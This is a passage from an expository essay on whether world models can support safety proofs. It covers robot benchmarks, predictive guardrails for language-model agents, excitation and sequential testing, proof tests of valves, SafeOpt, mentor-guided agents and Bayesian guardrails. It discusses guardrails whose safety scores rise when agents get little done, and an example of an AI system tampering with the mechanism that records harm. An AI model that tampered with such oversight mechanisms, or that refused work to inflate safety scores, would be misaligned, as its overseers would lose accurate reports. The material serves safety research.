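Missing coverage thus caused a substantial part of the error in every model, but in five of the six, about three quarters or more of the error remained after the training data became more varied. The new data also contained the same kinds of commands as the test, so the improvement does not show that the models would work on a kind of command missing from both.

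Another experiment, on ten tasks, shows that better training can reduce some of the remaining error. More varied data lowered the error of the researchers' own model from 35.2 to 26.4 millimetres. Adding two training objectives while keeping that data lowered it further, to 19.3 millimetres. One objective trained the model's internal features to predict the movement of the robot's hands, and the other trained the model to match how the outcome changes when the commands change.

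### Comparing predictions with real robots

A simulator may be wrong about contact, liquids or cloth, so *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predictions with recordings of real robots and human hands. Each model receives the first image and the recorded actions, and must predict the rest of the recording. The 335 episodes cover picking fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling a drawer. In the episodes that people controlled, about 40 per cent of the attempts fail.

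Including failed attempts matters because a world model that always predicts success can score well on the successful ones. In one example, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit, but the world model predicts that it lifts the fruit. The benchmark therefore scores the physical outcome and the movement separately, each from 0 to 100. A model that interprets images judges whether each outcome is correct.

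The table shows results for AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, under human control.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole episode | Movement, whole episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 38 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 25 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 29 |

Even the model that followed the movement best often predicted the wrong outcome. When a learned policy controlled the robot, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 79 for movement and 57 for outcomes, while IRASim scored 52 for movement and 62 for outcomes. A safety proof about collisions or spills requires correct predictions of both the movement and the outcome.

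These errors cannot be attributed to missing coverage. Before the test, the models were trained on AgiBot recordings of the same four tasks, and about 20 per cent of the recorded attempts failed or were poorly executed. The lower scores over whole episodes suggest that errors accumulate, which can also happen with familiar actions. Duan and colleagues did not compare versions of a model trained with and without particular actions, and they describe their explanations for the differences between models as hypotheses.

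### Predictions that guard a language-model agent

A language-model agent can delete files or send private data to the wrong person. Some developers therefore have a world model, often another language model, predict the consequences of each proposed action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such predictions help.

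They compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction, and agents whose actions a guard could block based on a prediction. Four language models worked on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. On the digital tasks, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100. GLM-5.3-Flash gained the most, from 64 to 75, but its task completion score fell from 86 to 77. Letting agents ask for predictions, without a guard, lowered the safety scores of two of the four models.

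On the household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but lowered it for the other three models. Blocking used about three times as many tokens as running without predictions on these tasks, and about six times as many on the digital tasks.

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions themselves by having seven models forecast risks in recorded runs. Several models found far fewer risky actions when they had to look more than one action ahead, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Most recorded actions are safe, so a model can be right most of the time while missing many of the dangerous ones. For example, if 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never predicts a risk is 95 per cent accurate.

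These forecasts concern actions that agents actually took, so they don't show how well the models predict untried ones.

A higher safety score also does not prove that the predictions were right, because an agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the researchers replaced the explanations in the predictions with irrelevant text. The safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions completely, the safety score reached 90, but the completion score dropped to 14.

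In a final variation, the guard ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and used the observed result instead of a prediction. This should remove most errors about an action's immediate effect, whether they come from missing coverage or ordinary inaccuracy. Yet the safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with predictions. An action can pass this trial and still be followed by a violation several steps later.

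## How can a system test an action it would otherwise never take?

A guard for a software agent can first run a command in an isolated copy of the environment. Nobody can copy a wet road or a chemical reactor this way, so engineers have to try the action on the real system or on equipment much like it. Some trials could themselves be catastrophic, but many would do little harm. A hard stop on an empty road, for instance, takes a few seconds and wears the tyres slightly.

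### Adding a small random input

A trial can be very small. In the reactor from the feedback example, the everyday controller always sets the adjustment u to −x, where x is the temperature's difference from its target, so the runs follow x′ = 0.7x + noise whether b is the model's 0.5 or the true 2.0.

Now suppose the controller adds a new random number η at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that u = −x + η. Then

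x′ = 0.7x + bη + noise.

The model predicts that the random input will change the next temperature by 0.5η, but in the real reactor it changes it by 2.0η. The difference is 1.5η, or about 0.15 degrees in a typical step, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree. A single step therefore provides almost no evidence of the error, but the evidence accumulates over many steps.

Control engineers call such deliberate variation of the actions *excitation*. Without it, x + u is 0 at every step, so engineers can't learn from the records what happens when x and u vary separately. Excitation makes x + u equal to η, and the sum of η² grows by about 0.01 per step. Excitation is *persistent* if such sums keep growing for every combination of states and inputs. Tsiamis and colleagues show that the combination with the smallest sum limits how fast the estimates improve. In the reactor, engineers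 could estimate b with a standard error of about 0.1 after 10,000 steps.

### How many trials?

Rejecting the false model takes far fewer steps than that. As before, a sceptic bets against the model and multiplies the fortune at each step by the probability of the new temperature in the real reactor, divided by its probability in the model. The natural logarithm of this ratio measures the evidence in *nats*, so one nat multiplies the fortune by about 2.72. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the two predictions differ by d, the average evidence is d²/2 nats. For the reactor, this gives

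½ × 1.5² × 0.1² = 0.01125 nats per step.

For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the fortune must reach 20. That takes ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, or about 270 steps.

No test can do better on average. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, consider tests that have a false-alarm rate of at most α and are certain to reject a false model eventually. They prove that such a test needs on average at least

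ln(1/α) / (nats per trial)

trials. Their theorem requires independent trials with the same distribution. The reactor meets this condition once engineers subtract 0.7x from each new temperature. The sceptic's test comes close to the limit, and closer still as α shrinks.

The number of trials is therefore inversely proportional to the information in each one.

| Trial | According to the model | In reality | Nats per trial | Trials needed at the 5% level |
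| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor step, random input of 0.05 | b = 0.5 | b = 2.0 | 0.0028 | 1,070 |
| Reactor step, random input of 0.1 | b = 0.5 | b = 2.0 | 0.011 | 270 |
| Reactor step, random input of 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 2.0 | 0.045 | 67 |
| One use of a fallback | Works 99% of the time | Works 90% of the time | 0.14 | 21 |
| One emergency stop, measured with an error of about 2 m | 25 m | 50 m | 78 | 1 |

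(For the same fallback, the earlier calculation gave 0.071 nats because it averaged over the outcomes the model predicts. The number of trials depends on the average over actual outcomes.)

A stricter error level adds comparatively few steps. At 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the reactor with a random input of 0.1 needs about 610 steps.

Doubling the random input quadruples the information from each step, so the test needs a quarter of the steps, but it also quadruples the extra variance in the temperature. In the real reactor, an input of 0.1 adds 4 per cent to the variance of the noise, and an input of 0.2 adds 16 per cent. The total disturbance over the test stays about the same, so engineers can choose between a long test with small inputs and a short one with large inputs.

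The sceptic in this example bets that b is exactly 2.0, but real engineers would not know the value of b. They can spread the bets over many values, which usually makes the test only modestly longer. If the model allows a range of values for b, the value closest to the truth determines the number of trials. For a model that allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with a − b still 0.7, the test needs about 310 steps instead of 270.

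A gentle test is so useful here because b is the same for small and large adjustments. Tyres don't behave like this. If a vehicle randomly varied its gentle braking between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s², each stop would yield 0 nats of information about the grip in reserve, so the formula would give an infinite number of trials.

The input may also fail to reach the part of the system in question. Tsiamis and colleagues give an example in which the input affects one quantity, which affects a second with strength β, which affects a third with strength α. If β is tiny, learning α takes a very long time. They also report classes of systems in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

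### What exploration costs

Control theorists measure the performance lost to learning as *regret*, the total extra cost over T steps compared with the best controller for the true system. Most results concern the *linear–quadratic regulator* (LQR), a general version of the reactor in which each step's cost depends on the squares of the state and the action.

Exploration adds to the running cost, so designers usually shrink the random input at a carefully chosen rate, as *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) explains. Suppose the input's standard deviation at step t is proportional to t^(−1/4). The exploration cost depends on the square of the input, so it falls as 1/√t. According to Tsiamis and colleagues, the estimation error then also shrinks roughly as t^(−1/4), and the cost of using a wrong estimate depends on the square of that error, so it falls at the same rate. Over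 T steps, each cost adds up to a total proportional to √T. Shrinking the input faster would reduce the exploration cost but increase the cost of poor estimates by more.

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) proves that simple random inputs achieve the slowest possible growth in regret, the total performance lost relative to the optimal controller. Over T steps, regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so a run a hundred times as long has about ten times the regret, or about a tenth as much per step.

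Regret can grow much more slowly if ordinary control already gives the learner the information it needs. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2020) proves upper bounds on regret of order log² T for two such cases, and *Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2021) lowers these to about log T.

| What the learner does not know | Growth of regret |
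| --- | --- |
| How the state develops (A) and how actions affect it (B) | √T |
| Only A | log T |
| Only B, when the best controller responds clearly to the state | log T |
| Only B, when the best controller hardly acts | √T |

The reactor shows why the last two rows differ. Its runs determine a − bk. If engineers know a, they can subtract to get bk and divide by k to get b. This works well with k = 1, but with k = 0.01 the division makes any error in bk a hundred times larger. Cassel and colleagues prove that √T regret is then unavoidable for some systems, even with one state variable and one input. An emergency device that never operates is the extreme case, with k = 0.

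A learner can achieve low regret without discovering everything a safety proof needs. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) reports that, when some actions carry no cost, good control may not require full knowledge of the parameters. The fallback may depend on the parameters that everyday control can ignore.

A test can also never finish if the random input shrinks too fast. If the reactor's random input starts at 0.1 and shrinks as t^(−1/4), the average evidence reaches 3 nats after about 18,000 steps, compared with 270 if the input stays at 0.1. If it shrinks as 1/t, the average evidence never exceeds 0.02 nats. Even with an endless record, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate then has at most about a 10 per cent chance of finding the error.

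### Randomising the choice

Random inputs also remove confounding. Suppose the reactor's operator sometimes notices extra heat that the sensors miss, and orders just enough extra cooling to cancel it. The temperature then behaves as if there had been neither, so the cooling seems to have no effect in the records, and an analyst might conclude that b is zero.

The random input η does not have this problem, because it is independent of the hidden heat, the operator's decisions and the noise. If the analyst multiplies each new temperature by the η that preceded it and averages over many steps, everything unrelated to η averages out to zero. What remains is

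average of η · x′ = b × average of η² = b × 0.01.

An average of 0.02 therefore shows that b is 2.0, whatever the operator did.

When the system chooses between discrete actions, a weighted coin flip can replace η. Suppose a vehicle brakes hard at a random 1 per cent of the stops it makes with nobody close behind, and 30 per cent of those stops are on wet roads. About one in 330 such stops is then a hard stop on a wet road, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 such stops is about 95 per cent.

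Engineers can weight the coin differently in different recorded situations, provided they log the weights and keep the probability of hard braking above zero in every situation where they need to know its effect. If the controller skips the coin whenever its camera detects a wet road, it never tests hard braking on wet roads.

### Ruling out models safely

A coin ignores how dangerous an action might be. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learner that experiments only with actions that are safe according to every model it still considers possible. It works as follows:

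1. Before the system runs, designers assemble a finite set of candidate models. Each comes with a proof that its control rules keep the system safe, and with a controller monitor and a model monitor from ModelPlex.
2. After each action, the learner discards every candidate whose model monitor rejects the result.
3. The learner then considers only the actions that all the remaining candidates' controller monitors permit.
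4. Among these, it usually picks an action for its reward. At a preset rate, it instead picks one whose result will rule out a candidate, if there is one.

Fulton and Platzer produce the candidate models with procedures that change a model and its safety proof together. One procedure replaces an unknown braking rate with a measured value, another adds a disturbance, and a third lets a stationary obstacle move.

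Suppose the vehicle starts with two candidate models: the emergency brake slows it at 8 m/s² in one and at 4 m/s² in the other. At 20 m/s, it must keep 50 metres clear, because stopping with the weaker brake would take that distance. An emergency stop is then safe under both models, and the stopping distance shows which one is wrong. If the vehicle stops in 25 metres, the learner discards the model with the weaker brake and may keep a shorter distance from then on.

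Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate. The accurate model's monitor accepts every result, so the learner never discards that model. Every action must therefore satisfy that model's control rules, and the model's safety proof covers the next state. They also prove that the chance of a false model remaining among the candidates falls to zero over time, provided that in every state some action is safe in all the candidates and would show that the false model is wrong.

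Without that condition, a hasty experiment can waste the only opportunity to tell the candidates apart. In the counterexample, the learner can set a quantity x to 0 or 1, but only once, at the start. Under the three candidates, x then stays constant, grows at a rate of 5, or grows at a rate equal to its current value. If x in fact stays constant and the learner sets it to 0, the result rules out the second candidate but not the third, under which x would also stay at 0. Setting x to 1 would have distinguished all three.

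Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration and changed at random between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, their learner had no safety violations, crashed 204 fewer times than an earlier method, and earned more reward. In another simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into the road. The learner restored its full set of candidates when it moved from one task to the next.

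These guarantees hold only if the set contains an accurate model. Suppose the real brake achieves only 3 m/s², so that an emergency stop takes 67 metres. The experiment that was safe in both candidates can then cause a crash. The monitors would reject both candidates during the stop, leaving none. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, as written, would then permit every action, because "safe in all remaining candidates" is trivially true when none remain. A designer would have to add a fallback for that case.

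Adding more pessimistic candidates makes such a failure less likely but restricts the system more. For example, a candidate in which the brake slows the vehicle at 1 m/s² would require 200 metres of clear space until an experiment ruled that candidate out.

### Testing dormant equipment on a schedule

Factories and power plants have long tested actions that everyday operation doesn't require. A shutdown valve may stay open for years and then have to close within seconds. If it has rusted open, nobody will notice until an emergency or a test. A *proof test* operates such equipment on a schedule to find hidden faults. (The word "proof" here has nothing to do with mathematics.)

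Engineers rate such equipment by its average *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when needed. Suppose dangerous hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ, and a test every τ hours finds and repairs them all. At time t after a test, the probability of a fault is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when this is small. It rises from 0 just after one test to about λτ just before the next, so the average is

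λτ/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand derive this formula for a single component in their lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. For λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every 8,760 hours (one year), it gives 0.0044, or about one failure in 230 emergencies. With a test every ten years, the figure rises to about one in 23.

Most tests find no fault. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with twice that fault rate will pass about 56 yearly tests before one reveals a fault. The owner of an installation with 25 such components can expect to find one about every two years. A single owner whose tests have all passed therefore knows little about λ and has to rely on pooled data from many similar devices.

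The formula applies to faults that develop between tests, but a wrong braking rate in a world model is present from the start. One emergency stop under the right conditions would reveal the error, and later tests would show whether the brake had worn since.

### What a mild test leaves untested

A full test may require a plant to shut down, so operators often test only part of the function, for example by moving a valve slightly without closing it. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, illustrates how much this helps. The valve develops 0.016 dangerous faults per year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years. With full tests alone, the average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032.

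A partial test every three months can detect faults that make up 0.009 of the yearly rate, such as a stuck valve. It cannot detect the other 0.007, which include a valve that moves but does not close completely. The average becomes

0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 ≈ 0.015.

The second term alone is 0.014, so even hourly partial tests could not lower the average below that. If nobody ever ran the full test, the chance of an undetected fault would keep rising, reaching about 13 per cent after 20 years.

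A valve can also pass a complete movement test and still fail in an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned plant operators about this in *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989). The usual test opened and closed each valve and measured how long it took, generally without pressure or flow in the pipe. In an accident, the valve might have to close against the rush of fluid from a broken pipe. The NRC concluded that the usual test alone did not give enough assurance for such conditions, and wrote that operators could not clearly extrapolate from tests at low or moderate pressure.

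Operators then tested many valves with and without flow. NRC's *Periodic Verification of Design-Basis Capability of Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valves* (1996) reports that some failed to operate properly. Others worked during the test but, according to later analysis, might not have worked in the accidents they were designed for. The force needed to move a valve depends heavily on pressure and flow, neither of which is present in a still pipe. According to an NRC presentation, many valves needed more force under accident conditions than the industry's standard equation predicted.

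This is the same problem as with gentle braking. A test without flow exercises a valve's motor but reveals little about the force the motor will have to overcome. According to the NRC's 1989 letter, the most accurate check was a test at or near accident conditions, either in the plant or on a prototype. But tests with very high flow damaged some valves, so the NRC did not prefer tests with flow for repeated checks. It accepted a method that combines tests without flow with calculations of the greatest force a valve might need. In the 1989 letter, the NRC also did not ask operators to simulate a broken pipe in a working plant, although it told them to include one in their calculations.

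## What can be said of an action too dangerous to try?

Breaking a pipe in a working plant to test a safety valve could cause the accident that the proof is meant to rule out. In such cases engineers have to infer the outcome from other evidence, and every such inference assumes a link between the untried action and something they already know.

### Assuming that nothing changes suddenly

One such link is smoothness, the idea that similar actions in similar situations have similar effects. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose that the world model and the actual world both have Lipschitz constants of at most L, and that they differ by η about some dangerous action. At a distance r from that action, each prediction has changed by at most Lr. Even if the two have moved towards each other, they still differ by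 at least

η − 2Lr.

If engineers can detect any difference greater than ε, they will notice the error in every trial closer than

(η − ε)/2L.

Aguilar Martín proves this for states and actions together, with distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. With η = 1, ε = 0.1 and L = 3, the radius is 0.15. A trial within that radius is sure to expose the error, but the result of a trial farther away may match the model's prediction exactly.

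In the braking example, the modeled vehicle slows at whatever rate the controller demands, up to 8 m/s², but the real vehicle on the slippery road does so only up to 4 m/s². Both relationships have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and at a demand of 8 they differ by 4. If engineers can measure differences of more than 0.2, the radius is (4 − 0.2)/2 = 1.9, so any demand between 6.1 and 8 is sure to reveal the error. They could therefore try a gentler stop than the one they fear. But if the road allowed braking up to 7 m/s², the error at full braking would be only 1 and the radius only 0.4. Everyday stops at 2 m/s² fall outside the radius in either case.

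A region of this radius fills a much smaller share of the space when many quantities matter. For k quantities, the two models visibly disagree over a volume of at least ((η − ε)/L)ᵏ, unless the region lies at the edge of the possible range. With the numbers above, this is 0.3ᵏ. If each quantity ranges from 0 to 1, that is 9 per cent of the space for two quantities and about six millionths for ten. A tester who picked cases at random might then need about 170,000 trials on average to hit the ten-quantity region once.

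The designer has to assume a value for L. If two trials 0.1 apart have outcomes that differ by 0.5, then L is at least 5, and an assumed value of 3 is wrong. But no finite set of trials can confirm that L is at most 3, because the outcome could change more steeply between any two of them. The designer can choose a larger L to be safe, but raising L from 3 to 30 would shrink the radius from 0.15 to 0.015.

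Some systems have no finite L. In the hidden-wall experiments, the cart's speed drops to zero the moment it touches the wall, however small the step that took it there. Aguilar Martín distinguishes such jumps from kinks, where the outcome bends sharply but does not jump. The slippery road has a kink at 4 m/s², so the smoothness argument covers it. The argument does not cover the wall, because the model can be wrong at one position with no sign of the error a millimetre away.

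### Expanding outwards from safe actions

*SafeOpt*, an algorithm from 2015, uses smoothness to choose which actions to try. It starts with at least one action that engineers know to be safe, and tries a new one only if the assumptions guarantee that it is safe too. Each result may allow the algorithm to try more actions.

Suppose a pump's pressure must not exceed 10 bar. At a speed of 20 the pressure is 6 bar, and the engineers assume that it rises by at most 0.5 bar per unit of speed. If they are right, the pressure cannot exceed 10 bar at any speed up to 28. They try 28 and measure 7 bar, which extends the safe range to 34. They then try 34 and measure 8.5 bar, which extends it to 37.

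Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a statistical model that gives each setting an estimate and a margin of error. It treats a setting as safe only if it would be safe at the pessimistic end of that margin. With high probability, it never crosses the limit and eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach in safe steps. It cannot cross an unsafe gap to reach another safe region.

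All this depends on the assumed constants. If the pressure rises by 2 bar per unit of speed above 34, instead of the assumed 0.5, the trial at 37 that the method approves produces 14.5 bar. None of the earlier measurements contradicted the assumption. The margins of error depend on a further constant, which limits how irregular the unknown function can be. Later critics objected that users rarely know this constant, and that practical versions often replaced the theorem's required margin with a hand-picked one. The safety theorem does not cover those versions.

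Testing in small steps also requires a quantity that can be changed gradually. Engineers can raise a pump's speed a little at a time, but they cannot partly fire an explosive bolt to learn what a full firing would do.

### An agent that leaves nothing untried

SafeOpt may leave some actions untried forever. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that in a dangerous world, an agent that instead keeps exploring until it has missed nothing will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

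They study agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from the agent's current position. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better from inside the trap.

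The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", a course of action whose long-run value approaches the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent will either be destroyed or lose every real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer harm itself could hardly do anything else.

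An agent that must do well in every computable environment has to keep trying every action, even a dangerous one, because whatever it has observed so far, some computable environment fits those observations and gives a very high reward for the dangerous action next time. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the chance of destruction is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and over 99 per cent after 5,000. Only an agent that already expected nearly perfect rewards would have no reason to keep exploring, and the "no heaven" condition excludes that case.

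Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues compare this with the common assumption that noise follows a normal distribution. Methods based on normal noise often do only slightly worse when the noise is different, but methods based on ergodicity leave out irreversible mistakes, which matter most.

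The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A designer can avoid it by telling the agent that certain actions are deadly, but the agent then trusts the designer about something it will never test. The dogmatic agent described earlier also relied on a belief it never tested, and that belief was false.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can also leave the exploring to someone who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, and is more likely to when it expects to learn a lot from the result. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

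Mentee reasons about which of many possible worlds it is in, which can require an enormous amount of computation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces that reasoning with an assumption about similar situations. At each step, the agent sees an input x, such as a description of the traffic, and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, it learns which action the mentor would take, and that action determines the payoff. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes these payoffs.

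The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs, which makes the task much harder than ordinary learning. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero. But an average loss of 0.1 per cent over 1,000 steps leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

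They assume what they call *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, there must be some number L such that for any two inputs

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

Following the mentor's advice for a similar situation is almost as safe as following the advice for the present one. If L is 0.1 and the two situations are 0.05 apart, using the advice for the similar situation adds at most half a percentage point to the risk. The agent does not need to know L, but L must exist. Unlike the earlier smoothness condition, this one requires only that the mentor's advice carry over, not that the agent predict what any action does.

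Even so, their first theorem shows that if the mentor's policy can be anything consistent with local generalization, every algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or, in the worst case, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor never causes one.

The positive theorem restricts the mentor. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and one of two conditions must hold:

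- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. For policies that choose between two actions, this is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force on the best possible learner.
- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers, and the inputs are *σ-smooth*. The second part means that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely.

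Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that meets both requirements.

A simple driving rule shows why there are two conditions. Suppose the mentor brakes hard whenever an obstacle is closer than some threshold between 0 and 100 metres, and gently otherwise. An opponent could present an obstacle at 50 metres, then at 25 or 75, always choosing the point halfway between the nearest known "gently" and the farthest known "hard". The learner could be wrong every time, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. But the VC dimension is only 1, because no threshold gives "gently" for the nearer of two obstacles and "hard" for the farther. If σ is 0.1, the opponent can put no more than 10 per cent of the obstacles in any one-metre stretch, so it can no longer place them as precisely.

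These theorems compare the agent with the mentor. If the mentor avoids catastrophe 90 per cent of the time, the agent's chance of avoiding it approaches a value close to 90 per cent. A mentor who wrongly believes that the emergency brake can stop the car in 25 metres will recommend keeping 25 metres clear, and the agent will learn to do the same. The agent won't be corrected, because it sees the mentor's choices but not the payoffs. The untested claim about the brake has become a claim about the mentor's knowledge of the brake, which may come only from gentle stops.

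### Keeping every plausible world

Without a mentor, a designer has to decide which possible worlds to take seriously. The records are not enough to decide this for cases they do not cover, so, as Aguilar Martín points out, a preference for the correct model has to come from the specification or the prior.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest using all the theories that fit the data instead of choosing one. If several theories fit equally well and one of them is correct, the highest risk that any of them predicts is at least as high as the true risk, even though nobody knows which theory is correct. A *guardrail*, a program that checks each action before an AI system takes it, can therefore block any action whose highest predicted risk is too great.

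Real theories are not all equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight each by its *posterior*, its probability given the data. They rank the theories by posterior and keep a theory only if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory. If

α < δ · P*,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays on the list at every step. The highest risk predicted by any theory on the list is then never below the true risk, for any action at any time.

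The proof starts from the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average, like the fortune of the sceptic who bets against a true model. The inequality that limited the sceptic's false alarms therefore applies here too, and the probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ · P* is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it also stays above α. Since the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then meets the condition for staying on the list.

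This result still holds when the data contain no information about an action. Suppose there are three theories about the emergency brake: it is strong and slows the vehicle at 8 m/s² (prior 0.94), it is weak and slows the vehicle at 4 m/s² (prior 0.05), or it does nothing (prior 0.01). All three make the same predictions about gentle stops, so these probabilities never change while the vehicle brakes gently. The table shows what the guardrail does at 20 m/s if the brake is weak.

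| α | Theories kept | Distance the vehicle must keep clear | Guarantee that the weak brake stays on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | All three | 100 m (enough for a gentle stop) | About 96% |
| 0.02 | Strong and weak | 50 m | About 60% |
| 0.1 | Strong only | 25 m | None |

With α at 0.1, the guardrail allows the distance that leads to a crash. Lowering α to 0.002 makes the guardrail safe but the emergency brake useless. The best setting here is 0.02, but the designer can't know that without knowing how good the brake is.

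The theorem also requires the true theory to have a positive prior. If the brake achieves 3 m/s², none of the three theories is right and the guarantee no longer holds. Spreading the prior over more theories makes it less likely that the true one is missing, but requires a smaller α. With a million equally probable theories and δ at 1 per cent, α must be below one in 100 million, and the list will probably include some very pessimistic theories. Bengio and colleagues name the resulting excess caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one possible remedy.

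They also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm never understates the true risk. But the theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough, and it requires every theory to predict a different distribution of observations. The three theories about the brake all predict the same gentle stops, so the theorem does not apply to them.

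### Deaths and caution in a simulated bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent could see which of ten features each arm had, but not which features added to the reward. If a reward exceeded a certain threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so pursuing high rewards conflicted with safety. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 of them for each guardrail setting.

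The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged the predicted risk over all theories. Even a guardrail given the hidden list allowed many deaths when it permitted a 10 per cent risk per step, because the chance of an explosion over 25 such steps is 93 per cent.

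Untried actions are easier to judge in this setting than in the emergency braking example, for two reasons. The hidden list is always one of 1,024 possibilities, and the agent starts by giving each the same probability, so the true theory always has a positive prior. The arms also share features, so a reward from one arm provides evidence about arms the agent has never pulled, whereas gentle braking provides almost no evidence about how much grip remains.

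A closer example in the same paper is an AI system that might tamper with the mechanism that records harm. Under one theory, the safety signal shows when harm has occurred, and under another, it shows when harm has been recorded. The two theories make identical predictions until the first time the record is false, so no earlier data can favour either. If α is small enough, the list will very probably contain both. A guardrail could then block the first act of tampering, provided the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

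### Questions to which any answer fits

A learned model may also give no definite probability for the outcome of an untried action. The probability of a crash given hard braking is P(crash and hard braking) divided by P(hard braking), which is again 0/0 if the model assigns hard braking a probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues note this restriction in their framework, where a theory of the records yields transition probabilities only for state-action pairs to which it assigns a positive probability.

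A neural network that has learned to estimate such ratios will still output a number for hard braking. Since every number is consistent with its training objective, the output may depend on chance details of training. If the system has its own goals, the output could even serve them. Very small probabilities cause a similar problem. If hard braking has a probability of one in a million, an error of one in two million in the numerator changes the answer by 50 percentage points.

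One safeguard is to refuse any question whose premise contradicts the training data or is extremely improbable, which prevents confident answers that the data don't support. But a safety proof that relies on the emergency brake needs an answer to such a question, so someone has to supply the brake's effect from a source other than the records, such as a causal model.

### The replies of the guaranteed-safe authors

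Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. They reply, in part, that the best current theories in physics are completely accurate within certain domains, and that quantum gravity, for example, makes no difference to present-day AI systems. A proof based on those theories can be trusted if the specification also requires the system to stay within the domain where the theories hold.

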